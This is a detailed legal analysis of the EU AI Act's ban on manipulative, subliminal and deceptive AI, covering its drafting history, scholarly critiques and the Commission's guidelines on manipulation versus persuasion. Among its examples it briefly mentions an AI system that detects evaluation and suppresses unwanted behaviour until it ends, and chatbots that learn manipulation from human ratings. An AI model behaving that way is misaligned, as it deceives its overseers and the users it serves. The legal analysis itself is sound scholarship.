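# How the EU AI Act defines covert manipulation and separates it from persuasion

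## What the Act prohibits and who enforces it

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It leaves systems with little or no risk unregulated. Others, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency requirements. "High-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, must meet a long set of requirements, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official introduction to the law, lists nine. The first is manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Advertisers, campaigners and doctors may lawfully use AI to try to change what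 people do, so the ban has to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. That distinction depends largely on what the person being influenced was able to notice.

The ban applies to providers, which develop an AI system and place it on the market or put it into service, and to deployers, which use one in a professional capacity. It also covers companies outside the EU if they supply the EU market or if people in the EU use their system's output. The Act does not define most of the ban's key terms. The main aid to interpreting them is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025; "the guidelines"), which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

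### The wording of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) is a single long sentence. Paragraph 60 of the guidelines breaks it into four conditions:

1. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it.
2. The system must deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. Material distortion of how a person or group behaves must be "the objective, or the effect" of the technique. It comes about by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which leads them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken".
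4. Significant harm must follow from the distorted behaviour, or be "reasonably likely" to follow, whether it falls on the person influenced, on someone else or on a group.

All four conditions must hold, and paragraph 61 requires a "plausible causal link" that runs from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm. The ban therefore does not cover a hidden technique that could not change anyone's decision, or one that changes decisions harmlessly. The guidelines give the example of security training in which an AI system sends staff mock phishing messages that exploit their biases without their knowledge but cause no significant harm. The causal link is also missing if the harm has another source, as when a user becomes depressed over events in private life that the provider could not have known about. The system's opacity may affect whether a causal link is found, but the guidelines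 do not specify in which direction.

The ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and this condition is easy to meet. A system is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU, whether for payment or free of charge, and whether through an app, a download or a programming interface. Putting into service includes building a system for one's own use. "Use" covers the system's whole life, including misuse the provider did not foresee. The ban covers general-purpose chatbots as well as purpose-built systems, and open-source systems are not exempt. The Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, or to systems built solely for scientific research. People who use a system for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, but this exemption does not cover criminal use.

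### Three kinds of technique

Any one of the three kinds of technique is enough for the ban, and a system may combine them.

A subliminal technique works beyond conscious awareness, so that the person does not notice the influence, how it works or how it affects their decision. The standard example is an image flashed too briefly for the viewer to notice. The guidelines also include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that the user misses another, and "temporal manipulation", in which it alters the user's sense of time, causing impatience and dependence. This is a wide reading of "subliminal", since in misdirection everything may be in plain view, and a court could well prefer a narrower one.

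A purposefully manipulative technique is one designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a situation that makes someone easier to sway. Examples in the guidelines include background sound that raises a user's anxiety and messages that an AI system tailors to an individual's personal data. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission does not require the provider or deployer to intend harm. A technique can qualify even if the system learned to manipulate on its own, from training data full of manipulation or because people rated manipulative answers more highly during training. But manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count, so long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. The line between learned and incidental manipulation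 is unclear, and it could easily become the main point in dispute for a chatbot trained on human approval.

A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice to run a scam. Another example is a system that learns to detect when it is being evaluated and suppresses unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ends. Ordinary "hallucination", where a generative system unintentionally invents facts, may not count as a deceptive technique. The provider has a stronger case if it warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health, education and elections.

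The guidelines don't address an ambiguity in the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". "Purposefully" could modify both adjectives, in which case the ban would cover deception only when it is deliberate. The Commission reads the phrase as if the adverb modified only "manipulative", since it counts techniques that have the effect of deceiving people, even without intent.

### What may be hidden from a person

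The cases that the ban might reach involve different forms of unawareness. A person may not notice the stimulus itself, such as a word shown too briefly to read or a voice masked by music. A person may perceive the stimulus but not know how it works, as when someone reads a message without realising that software used their personal data to tailor it to their weak points. The aim may be hidden, as with a chatbot that is presented as a helper but designed to push users towards purchases. Or the person may be wrong about who or what is influencing them, and mistake a machine for a human being or a stranger for a relative.

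Neither the Act nor the guidelines contain this fourfold division. It builds on paragraph 65 of the guidelines, which covers only subliminal techniques and under which a person may be unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values and opinions. The hidden aim comes from paragraph 82, where the Commission observes that a system's instructions and sales material seldom state a manipulative objective. The hidden identity comes from the Commission's examples of deception. The division has no separate category for effects on the decision, because a person can miss them whichever of the four things is hidden.

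The division separates cases that the word "covert" groups together. A voter who debates with a bot posing as a neighbour reads every word of the argument and is mistaken only about its author, while a shopper exposed to a flashed image has nothing to read or answer. The division has no legal force. Hiding one of the four things does not by itself break the law, and under recital 29 in the Act's preamble, the ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist.

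### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

The phrase "the objective, or the effect" gives an authority two ways to show that a system meets this part of the test. It can show that the provider, the deployer or the system itself pursued the distortion. The system's declared purpose does not settle this, since companies rarely declare a manipulative aim. Alternatively, the authority can show the effect alone, even if no one intended it. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot, meant to keep people healthy, that exploits certain users' vulnerabilities and steers them into excessive sport without rest or water, which they would not otherwise have done. A heart attack is a foreseeable result. The ban applies if the provider took no appropriate measures against this, even if it meant the chatbot to help users.

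In paragraph 84 the Commission goes a step further: the effects need not have fully materialised, and it is enough that the system is capable of producing them. This is hard to square with the text of the Act, in which the technique works by "causing" people to take a decision. It also sits awkwardly beside paragraph 57, where the Commission itself wants the bans read narrowly because they interfere most with freedom and carry the highest fines. The Commission's justification is consistency with consumer law, where an authority need only show that a practice is likely to sway the average consumer. (That law may itself change: the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal of 11 November, would repeal the directive in question.)

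"Appreciably impairing" means substantially reducing someone's ability to decide in an informed and autonomous way. Minor influence and lawful persuasion fall below this threshold. Under paragraph 79 of the guidelines, an informed decision requires people to know their options, the risks and benefits of those options, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". On that reading, concealing the system's influence contributes to the impairment as well as being part of the technique. A buyer could know every relevant fact about a product and still not be properly informed, because they did not know how the seller's system was influencing them.

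Significant harm is a serious adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial or economic interests, and authorities judge it case by case. Paragraph 92 of the guidelines sets out five factors for them to weigh:

- the severity of the harm, including how different types of harm combine;
- its context, including the cumulative effect of many actions;
- its scale and intensity;
- the vulnerability of the people affected, since harm that is tolerable for most adults may be unacceptable for a child;
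- its duration, and whether anything can reverse it.

Encouraging someone to self-harm or commit violent crime meets the Act's threshold of significant harm, while bruises and passing discomfort generally do not. Psychological harm is harder to judge because it can build up slowly and is difficult to measure.

The number of victims counts towards the scale of the harm, but under paragraph 91 the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A scheme that tricked a million people out of two euros each would therefore probably fall outside the prohibition, even if it broke other laws. The European Commission accepts that harm to society at large may compound physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, but does not list it as a main type of harm. The prohibition therefore does not easily cover influence on voting, which need not cause any individual voter injury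 or loss.

### The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Like point (a), it requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or an appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission attributes that last difference to vulnerable people's reduced capacity to decide and to protect themselves. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's federal network agency, places chatbots that promote self-harm under point (a) and an AI toy that urges children into dangerous challenges under point (b). Where both bans seem to fit, the choice depends on the dominant aspect. Point (a) applies if the technique would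 work on anybody, and point (b) applies if the system targets one of the listed groups. Loneliness is not on the list, and under paragraph 109 of the guidelines it does not count as a specific socio-economic situation, such as extreme poverty or migration status, because anyone may be lonely. An app that exploits a lonely adult can still fall under point (a), but an authority then has to prove the technique and the impaired decision as well as the harm. If the lonely person is a child, point (b) can apply because of their age.

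### Dates, authorities and fines

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Supervision and fines came later, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. According to the guidelines, companies had to comply in the meantime because the bans have direct effect, so people affected could ask a national court for an injunction without waiting for a regulator.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment added points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5, which ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The wording of point (a) did not change. Unlike point (a), the new bans require no proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm. Their legal text also provides that "reasonable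 and adequate" safeguards can protect the provider of a system not intended for such material. For point (a), the principle that preventive measures count in a provider's favour appears only in the non-binding guidelines.

National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety law, are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, even if they are not a victim of it. If a case crosses borders, the European Commission can decide whether the system amounts to a banned practice, so that every member state treats it the same way. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees compliance by the EU's own institutions.

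The Digital Omnibus moved a large share of the likely cases to the European Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. So the AI Office supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, while a national authority normally supervises a start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model. National authorities also still supervise business customers that deploy a big company's chatbot. If a national authority suspects a system under the AI Office's control, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The AI Office can also take up complaints under Article 85.

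Fines run up to EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion risks a fine of up to EUR 700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in a discussion of the deepfake ban, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A start-up with a turnover of EUR 10 million therefore risks at most EUR 700,000. EU institutions face fines of up to EUR 1.5 million, and each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it is continuing. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a draft of the detailed rules would let any of six investigative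 steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Enforcement lags behind the rules. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus acknowledges delays in setting up national authorities. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. But in September, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), from the Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), described the agency as the supervisory authority and announced that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices. The newspaper may have meant the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, which it described in the same article. The agency's summary refers to prohibited practices in general, so the inspections cannot count as a first case on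 manipulation. A limited search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no complaint, investigation or decision under Article 5(1)(a) anywhere in the EU.

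## How the ban grew beyond subliminal techniques

The ban that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 covered only subliminal techniques. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the directly elected European Parliament then each adopted an amended version, and negotiators drew on both to settle the final text. Article 5(1)(a) therefore combines phrases from different drafts, and some of the hardest questions about its meaning concern how those phrases fit together.

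### Four versions of the ban

The Commission's proposal banned AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or another. An authority would have had to prove that someone meant to distort behaviour. The ban would not have covered systems that caused only financial loss.

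The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), a negotiating position dated 25 November, removed the need to prove a purpose by covering systems with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. It still applied only to subliminal techniques and only to physical or psychological harm.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the procedure. Parliament's version had the same words about objective or effect, but added manipulative and deceptive techniques, covered groups as well as individuals, and replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm".

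| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to the distortion | "In order to" | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Whose behaviour | A person's | A person's | A person's or a group's | A person's or a group's |
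| Impaired decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Kind of harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Likelihood of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |
| Who suffers it | The person or another person | The person or another person | The person, another person or a group | The person, another person or a group |

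The final Act's term "significant harm" widened the ban to include financial loss, which *Recital 29* mentions alongside physical and psychological health, but it also narrowed the ban by setting a minimum level of harm. A technique that made people mildly anxious could have fallen under the 2021 proposal, which had no such minimum, but would not fall under the final Act.

The requirement of an impaired decision, which comes from consumer law, also gives authorities more to prove. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) quotes the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which defines material distortion in almost the same words. Parliament's version leaves out the directive's references to consumers and transactions, so the test applies to patients and voters as well as shoppers.

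One of Parliament's additions, an exemption for subliminal techniques in approved therapies where the patient gave specific informed consent, is not in the final article. Only the Act's preamble deals with therapy. Under recital 29, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment carried out to medical standards. That wording comes largely from the Council and gives therapists less certainty than an exemption in the article would have.

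### What critics found wrong with the drafts

Legal scholars criticized the 2021 proposal mainly for covering too little. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) concluded that the proposal's provisions on manipulation "may have little practical impact". The paper describes manipulation as intentionally and covertly using someone else's decision-making for one's own ends by exploiting a vulnerability. The proposal included versions of intent, covertness and vulnerability, but it required harm to the victim instead of gain for the manipulator. A system that profited from manipulating people without harming anyone would have stayed legal.

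They also thought the harm requirement ignored how many small events can add up to serious harm even if none of them crosses a threshold. They compared this to domestic abuse, where English law was extended to cover patterns of coercive control because a focus on single assaults missed them. They thought the intent requirement invited evasion, because a vendor could sell a general-purpose system, leave the customer to configure it for manipulation, and deny any such aim. They likened this to stalkerware, which sellers disguise as software for keeping track of children.

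The Commission illustrated the ban with an AI system finding the inaudible sound that best keeps truck drivers driving for longer than is healthy and safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this example bordered on the fantastical.

Later drafts met several of these objections. The word "effect" partly deals with vendors who deny any aim of distorting behaviour, and the final recital counts harms that accumulate over time. Under the 2021 recital, nobody could presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from factors outside the provider's or user's control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that this would exclude harm from interactions between a system and its users, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app. The final recital also limits this exception to factors that the provider or deployer could not reasonably have foreseen.

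In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) argued that the ban was wrong to focus on "subliminal" techniques, because manipulative AI works by finding individual people's weak points and tailoring messages to them, and those messages can be visible. Cohen used the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between content and intent. If a film flashes pictures of cancerous lungs too briefly to be seen, viewers miss both the pictures and the intent to stop them smoking. If a tobacco company pays influencers to show its products in their posts, viewers see the products but miss the company's intent. The 2021 proposal covered only hidden content, as in the film example.

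Cohen also doubted that anyone could say where the subliminal ends, since tiredness, hunger and age all change what people notice. For example, a budget airline's website may pre-select a paid seat and put the free option in small print at the bottom of the page, where a careful reader can find it but many customers won't. A court could ask what an average person would notice, but that would give less protection to people with weaker senses and ignore the individual differences that AI can exploit. If the court instead asked what the particular customer noticed, a provider might be liable for a lapse of attention it did nothing to cause.

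Parliament dealt with the problem by adding other techniques to the ban, and left "subliminal" undefined. It is unclear how much of this was due to the critics. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, describe the amendments as partly a response to criticism of the draft. But the Council had replaced "in order to" before Cohen's article appeared in February 2023, and Zhong and colleagues wrote after Parliament's vote.

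Like Zhong and colleagues, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman complained in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that Parliament had not defined its new terms. Zhong and colleagues proposed that manipulation distorts the form of a judgement, while deception distorts its content. By that definition, a seller manipulates a buyer by opening with a very high price so that a merely high one looks reasonable, and deceives the buyer by inventing a previous price. Franklin and colleagues wanted the ban to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people like now and thereby what they do much later. They also warned against the exemption for therapy, since the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapeutics. The final article has no such exemption, but it defines none of the three techniques and still covers only behaviour and decisions. If a system shifts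 someone's tastes over several years, an authority has to trace the shift to a particular decision.

### Narrow and broad definitions of a subliminal technique

Bermúdez and colleagues asked how much the ban's existing wording could cover, while other critics wanted to rewrite it. They worked from the Council's text and offered their answer as guidance for designers rather than a test of legal compliance. They received funding from the technology company Huawei.

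The narrow definition of subliminal techniques comes from psychology. It covers stimuli that are strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. A car seat that vibrates imperceptibly to tell the driver about energy use would qualify.

Under the broad definition, a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the influence attempt, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Any one of these is enough. Paragraph 65 of the guidelines has an almost identical list.

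Bermúdez and colleagues found support for the broad definition in the Council's recital, which mentioned stimuli that people cannot perceive and then "other subliminal techniques", implying that some subliminal techniques do not rely on such stimuli. They also argued that the narrow definition misses most of the influence that worries people about AI.

One of their examples is a message from the ride-hailing company Uber, which used prompts to discourage drivers from ending their shifts. The app might tell a driver that they were six dollars short of forty dollars in net earnings. The driver can read the message, understand it and check the sum, so the narrow definition does not apply. But the forty-dollar target is arbitrary. It makes logging off feel like a loss, and the prospect of a loss motivates people more than the prospect of a gain. The broad definition applies if the driver does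 not know this, because they are then unaware of how the influence works and may not realise that it affected their decision to carry on.

For the ban to cover a message urging a driver to keep working, the final text would require an authority to show that the driver would otherwise have gone home. The authority would also have to show that the message appreciably impaired the driver's ability to make an informed decision, even though its figures were true, and that there was significant harm. One more fare at the end of an ordinary day causes no such harm, but a system that kept exhausted drivers on the road could make a serious accident reasonably likely.

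Bermúdez and colleagues argue that the broad definition covers less than it may seem to, because many AI systems have nothing to do with human decisions and a "technique" has to produce its effect predictably, which rules out an occasional misunderstanding. The ban also still requires distortion and harm. However, they accept that the definition covers messages that a company refines through repeated testing and personalisation, because users tend not to know about that process. This includes a good deal of ordinary online advertising. The word "subliminal" therefore excludes very little, and the other conditions have to separate harmful influence from the rest.

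Parliament's amendment reduced the need to stretch the word "subliminal" this far. An authority can now argue that the Uber message is manipulative and keep "subliminal" for things people cannot perceive.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Even the broad definition requires that the person be unaware of something, as does a well-known philosophical account of manipulation in general. In *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts conscious decision-making, often by exploiting a person's weaknesses.

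Cohen adopts this account because it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion is open, even when it appeals to emotion. People who use an app to quit smoking, for example, know what its emotional appeals are for. Coercion is also open, and although it takes away people's choices, it leaves them able to think clearly about their situation. Manipulation interferes with their thinking, because people cannot examine an influence they do not know about. On this view, manipulation is objectionable even when it benefits people, since they have had no chance to consider the manipulator's aims.

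However, some manipulation seems to happen openly. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree and a good proxy for manipulation, but they cite guilt trips as a classic case in which the victim may know what is going on. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), argues that manipulators can act openly. He identifies them instead as people who want a certain result and do not care whether their influence gives the other person good reasons for it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the main rival accounts, which hold that manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people into faulty beliefs and feelings, or puts pressure on them that falls short of coercion.

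Suppose a man tells his adult daughter to go on her holiday, adding that he will manage alone and is used to it by now. She knows that he is healthy and has friends nearby, that he wants her to stay, and that he is trying to make her feel guilty, as he has done before. She feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Most people would call this manipulation, even though she understood what he was doing.

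The father threatens nothing and removes no option, and if she goes she faces only the guilt he has stirred up, so someone who holds that manipulation must be hidden cannot easily explain the case as coercion. They could instead answer that she must have missed something, perhaps how strongly the guilt was affecting her. Bermúdez and colleagues give a similar explanation of the Council's reference to people who are aware but cannot resist. On their reading, such people know about the attempt, but not how it works or what it does to them. That is probably true of many real guilt trips. But it works as a general answer only if complete awareness always brings control, and Bermúdez and colleagues themselves note that a nudge can still work on people who know about it.

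The rival accounts explain the daughter's case better. If manipulation is a kind of pressure, her father is plainly manipulating her. Klenk's account gives the same result, provided the father does not care whether she has any reason to feel guilty. It also explains why the same appeal would be closer to persuasion if he were seriously ill and needed her, since it could then give her a good reason to stay. The idea of trickery fits less well because she believes nothing false, although guilt out of proportion to anything she has done might count as a faulty feeling. It is hardest to say that he has bypassed her reason, because she reasons correctly before giving in.

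The guilt trip is a strong objection to making hiddenness part of the definition of manipulation, but hiddenness can still serve as evidence. An investigator with a company's internal documents may be able to prove that the company concealed something from its customers, which is much easier than proving that the customers felt guilty without good reason.

### People who notice the influence and still give in

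The final Act leaves room for the ban to cover manipulation that people are aware of, but only in its preamble. *Recital 29* covers techniques that impair people's autonomy without their being aware of it, as well as techniques they are aware of if they "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist them". For instance, someone may know that criminals imitate voices with AI and still believe that the caller is their son.

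The idea that people might notice a technique and yet be unable to resist it comes from the Council of the EU, whose 2022 recital described "other subliminal techniques" in this way. This was close to a contradiction, because the Council had kept the requirement that a subliminal technique work beyond a person's consciousness. The European Parliament's recital had nothing similar. The final version applies the Council's idea to "manipulative or deceptive techniques", the category that Parliament had added, where it makes sense. Covertness is therefore typical of what the Act bans, but the Act requires it only of subliminal techniques.

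Even if an AI system rather than a father had pressured the daughter, it would be uncertain whether the recital covered her. She did not resist, but perhaps she could have. If giving in were enough, the recital would cover every successful appeal to emotion, including charity advertising. Its examples, machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality, suggest much stronger control over the person, although the recital mentions them only as technologies that could make manipulation easier.

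Another obstacle is that the article requires an impaired ability to make an "informed decision", and the daughter is very well informed. Recitals are not legally binding. Judges can use them to resolve an ambiguity in an article, but an authority would first have to show that the article is ambiguous, most likely by arguing that an informed decision must also be a free one.

That argument has some support. The European Commission already interprets the phrase as meaning an informed and autonomous decision, and Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed the same extension. The Future of Privacy Forum's commentary *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies people's ability to make autonomous decisions as the bans' underlying goal. But a court that took "informed" literally would leave a fully aware victim unprotected, despite the recital.

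### What "purposefully" adds

The Act can require a technique to be "purposefully" manipulative even though a distorting effect is enough, because "purposefully" concerns only the technique. A provider can intend to use a technique without intending its results. Nobody needs to intend the distorted behaviour or, under recital 29, the harm.

The word "purposefully" therefore matters even where an authority relies on effects. An online casino's designers might deliberately make its chatbot play on customers' fear of missing a win, hoping for slightly longer visits. If some customers stay all night and lose their savings, the ban can apply because of that effect, even though the designers never meant to distort anyone's decisions so badly. If the chatbot had instead learned the technique in training without anyone's knowledge, the ban would not apply under a strict reading of "purposefully".

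Zhong and colleagues objected that this gap would let a developer claim to have triggered people's mental shortcuts by accident, so they proposed replacing "purposefully" with "invokes". The legislators kept "purposefully", but the Commission has since closed much of the gap in its guidelines by interpreting the word to exclude little more than incidental manipulation.

Franklin and colleagues suggest a way to recognise a purpose without knowing what anyone was thinking. Drawing on earlier research, they hold that a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce it, and gains from it. The casino's chatbot might meet this test if its training rewarded long visits and it regularly mentioned missed jackpots to customers who were about to leave, but one unfortunate remark would not be enough. Training records could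 show what the system gained, but showing that it predicted the customer's reaction would be harder.

The article does not require a subliminal technique to be purposeful, so an authority that cannot prove a purpose has a reason to call the technique subliminal. The broad definition would often allow this, because people seldom know how manipulation works on them, even when it is unintended. Bermúdez and colleagues do require that the technique aim at influencing behaviour, but almost any sales system does that. If the courts adopt the narrow definition instead, providers will have much more to gain from arguing that any manipulation was accidental.

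## How the Commission's guidelines separate manipulation from persuasion

The European Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion" in paragraphs 127 to 133 of its guidelines. The term comes from the guidelines, and Article 5 does not mention persuasion. Roughly, influence is lawful persuasion if it is transparent, gives accurate information and leaves the person able to judge and refuse.

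Influence that does not fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion is not automatically illegal, because an authority would still have to prove all four of the ban's conditions. Much influence is therefore neither lawful persuasion in the Commission's sense nor covered by the ban, including some of the Commission's own examples.

### What weight the guidelines carry

On 4 February 2025, the Commission published a draft of the guidelines after approving its content. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), confirms that the guidelines are non-binding. LexisNexis' news item *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* noted that they still awaited formal adoption. The Commission formally adopted them in July, according to the University of Trento's BioDiritto summary, *Guidelines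 on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Bundesnetzagentur adds that they have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July.

BioDiritto's summary lists the same conditions for the ban as the February text, and the same exclusions for lawful persuasion, legitimate advertising and therapy. It is too short to rule out changes to individual paragraphs, and paragraphs 127 to 133 are numbered as in the February text.

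National authorities will probably start from the guidelines, because the European Commission wrote them to help authorities apply the bans uniformly, but judges are free to disagree with them. The Commission calls its examples "merely indicative" and plans to review the guidelines as cases come in, so a company whose practice closely resembles a lawful example has a good argument but no guarantee. Courts have somewhat more reason to follow Recital 29, because the legislators adopted it together with the Act, although it is not binding either. The legal weight of each part of the persuasion test therefore depends on whether it comes from the article, the recital or the Commission alone.

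### Five markers and where they come from

The Commission relies on five markers to separate manipulation from persuasion. It does not present them as a checklist, and it gives no rule for cases in which they conflict.

| Marker | Lawful persuasion | Manipulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | The person knows about the influence, and the system's aims and functioning are clear | The influence is usually covert | Article 5 for subliminal techniques, recital 29 in part for the others; the duty to explain is the Commission's own |
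| Accuracy | The information is relevant and accurate | The information may be false or misleading | Article 5 |
| Benefit | Both sides' interests align | The manipulator often gains at the person's expense | The Commission |
| Consent | The person freely chooses the influence | The person cannot choose freely, for lack of awareness | Recital 29 for medical treatment, otherwise the Commission |
| Other law | The practice complies with it | The practice circumvents it | Recital 29 for medical and commercial practices, otherwise the Commission |

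Accuracy has the firmest basis in the Act, because Article 5 names deceptive techniques and refers to people's ability to make an informed decision. Openness has less support. The article covers subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, but it contains no duty to explain a system's objectives and functioning. The European Commission adds that duty in paragraph 128 of its guidelines. Few advertisements would meet this standard, and shop assistants aren't expected to explain how their sales pitches work. It also goes well beyond the Act's separate transparency rule in Article 50, which requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine.

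The benefit marker has no basis in the article. An authority must show that someone suffered harm or was likely to, regardless of who benefited. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised this requirement in the 2021 proposal. The Commission treats gain as a sign of manipulation, but a company's profit cannot replace proof of actual or likely harm.

### Emotional appeals and harmless manipulation

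The European Commission writes in paragraph 128 of its guidelines that persuasion may appeal to "reason and emotions". Suppose a blood donation service uses an AI system to write to people who have stopped giving blood. The system picks the patient's story most likely to move each person, and the service explains this in the letter. If the patient is real and stocks are low, the letter appeals to emotion with true information, so a reader who feels sorry for the patient has a good reason to donate. The reader can also throw the letter away.

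Now suppose the system invents the patient, and the deceptive letter leads some people to give blood who otherwise would not have. The ban still does not apply, because giving blood at a clinic does not significantly harm a healthy adult.

Paragraph 134 confirms this for harmless manipulation in general, but systems that use it may still break other laws. Consumer law, for instance, does not require significant harm, so a shop whose chatbot invents a "previous price" for a toaster can break it without breaching Article 5. "Dark patterns" are interface designs that mislead or pressure users into things they did not mean to do. The EU's Digital Services Act already prohibits them on online platforms, but the Commission counts them as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act only when they are likely to cause significant harm.

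### Consent to techniques nobody can notice

Paragraph 130 of the guidelines gives the example of an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language better and faster. The Commission does not regard the system as manipulative if it operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice about whether to use it.

The learner cannot notice the stimuli but knows that they are there, what they are for and who supplies them. This is still a subliminal technique under the wording of Article 5, which has no exception for consent. The Commission's conclusion is easier to defend on the grounds that someone who signs up to learn Portuguese faster, and does, has come to no harm and has not taken a decision that they would otherwise have avoided.

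So consent can help to show that one of the ban's other conditions is missing, but it should not excuse a system that meets all of them. Consent also has to cover what the system does. If the language course played inaudible prompts to renew the subscription, the learner's agreement to the lessons would not cover them. Because people cannot object to a stimulus they do not perceive, the learner can choose only whether to start the course and when to stop.

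The therapeutic chatbot in paragraph 134 is harder to justify, because the example does not mention consent. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards a healthier lifestyle and away from habits such as smoking. Some users experience physical discomfort and stress while quitting. The European Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and unavoidable and the long-term benefits outweigh it. The Commission adds that there are "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits".

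That description is strange for a chatbot that relies on subliminal techniques, but it makes sense if the Commission means hidden aims. Users can't perceive the cues, but the chatbot has only its stated purpose. The guidelines list the example under harmless systems, not lawful persuasion, which suggests that a provider could stay outside the ban without disclosing the technique. Philosophers who think hidden influence is wrong even when it helps people would object, but they would have no grounds for a complaint under the ban.

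The weighing of benefits against discomfort is also questionable, because Article 5 refers only to harm. The Commission could have reached the same result without considering benefits, since brief and reversible harm tends to fall below the threshold under paragraph 92. If authorities applied this weighing, the provider of a chatbot that drove a few users into severe depression could point to all the people it had helped to stop smoking. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's example of a well-being chatbot, which falls under the ban despite its provider's good intentions.

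Recital 29 protects medical treatment. In paragraph 132, the European Commission accepts that psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation may include AI-enabled subliminal techniques if the treatment complies with the law and medical standards and the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents. The Commission does not mention consent for the stop-smoking chatbot, but the chatbot is lawful only as long as it is unlikely to do significant harm. The recital can protect proper medical treatment even when it carries serious risks.

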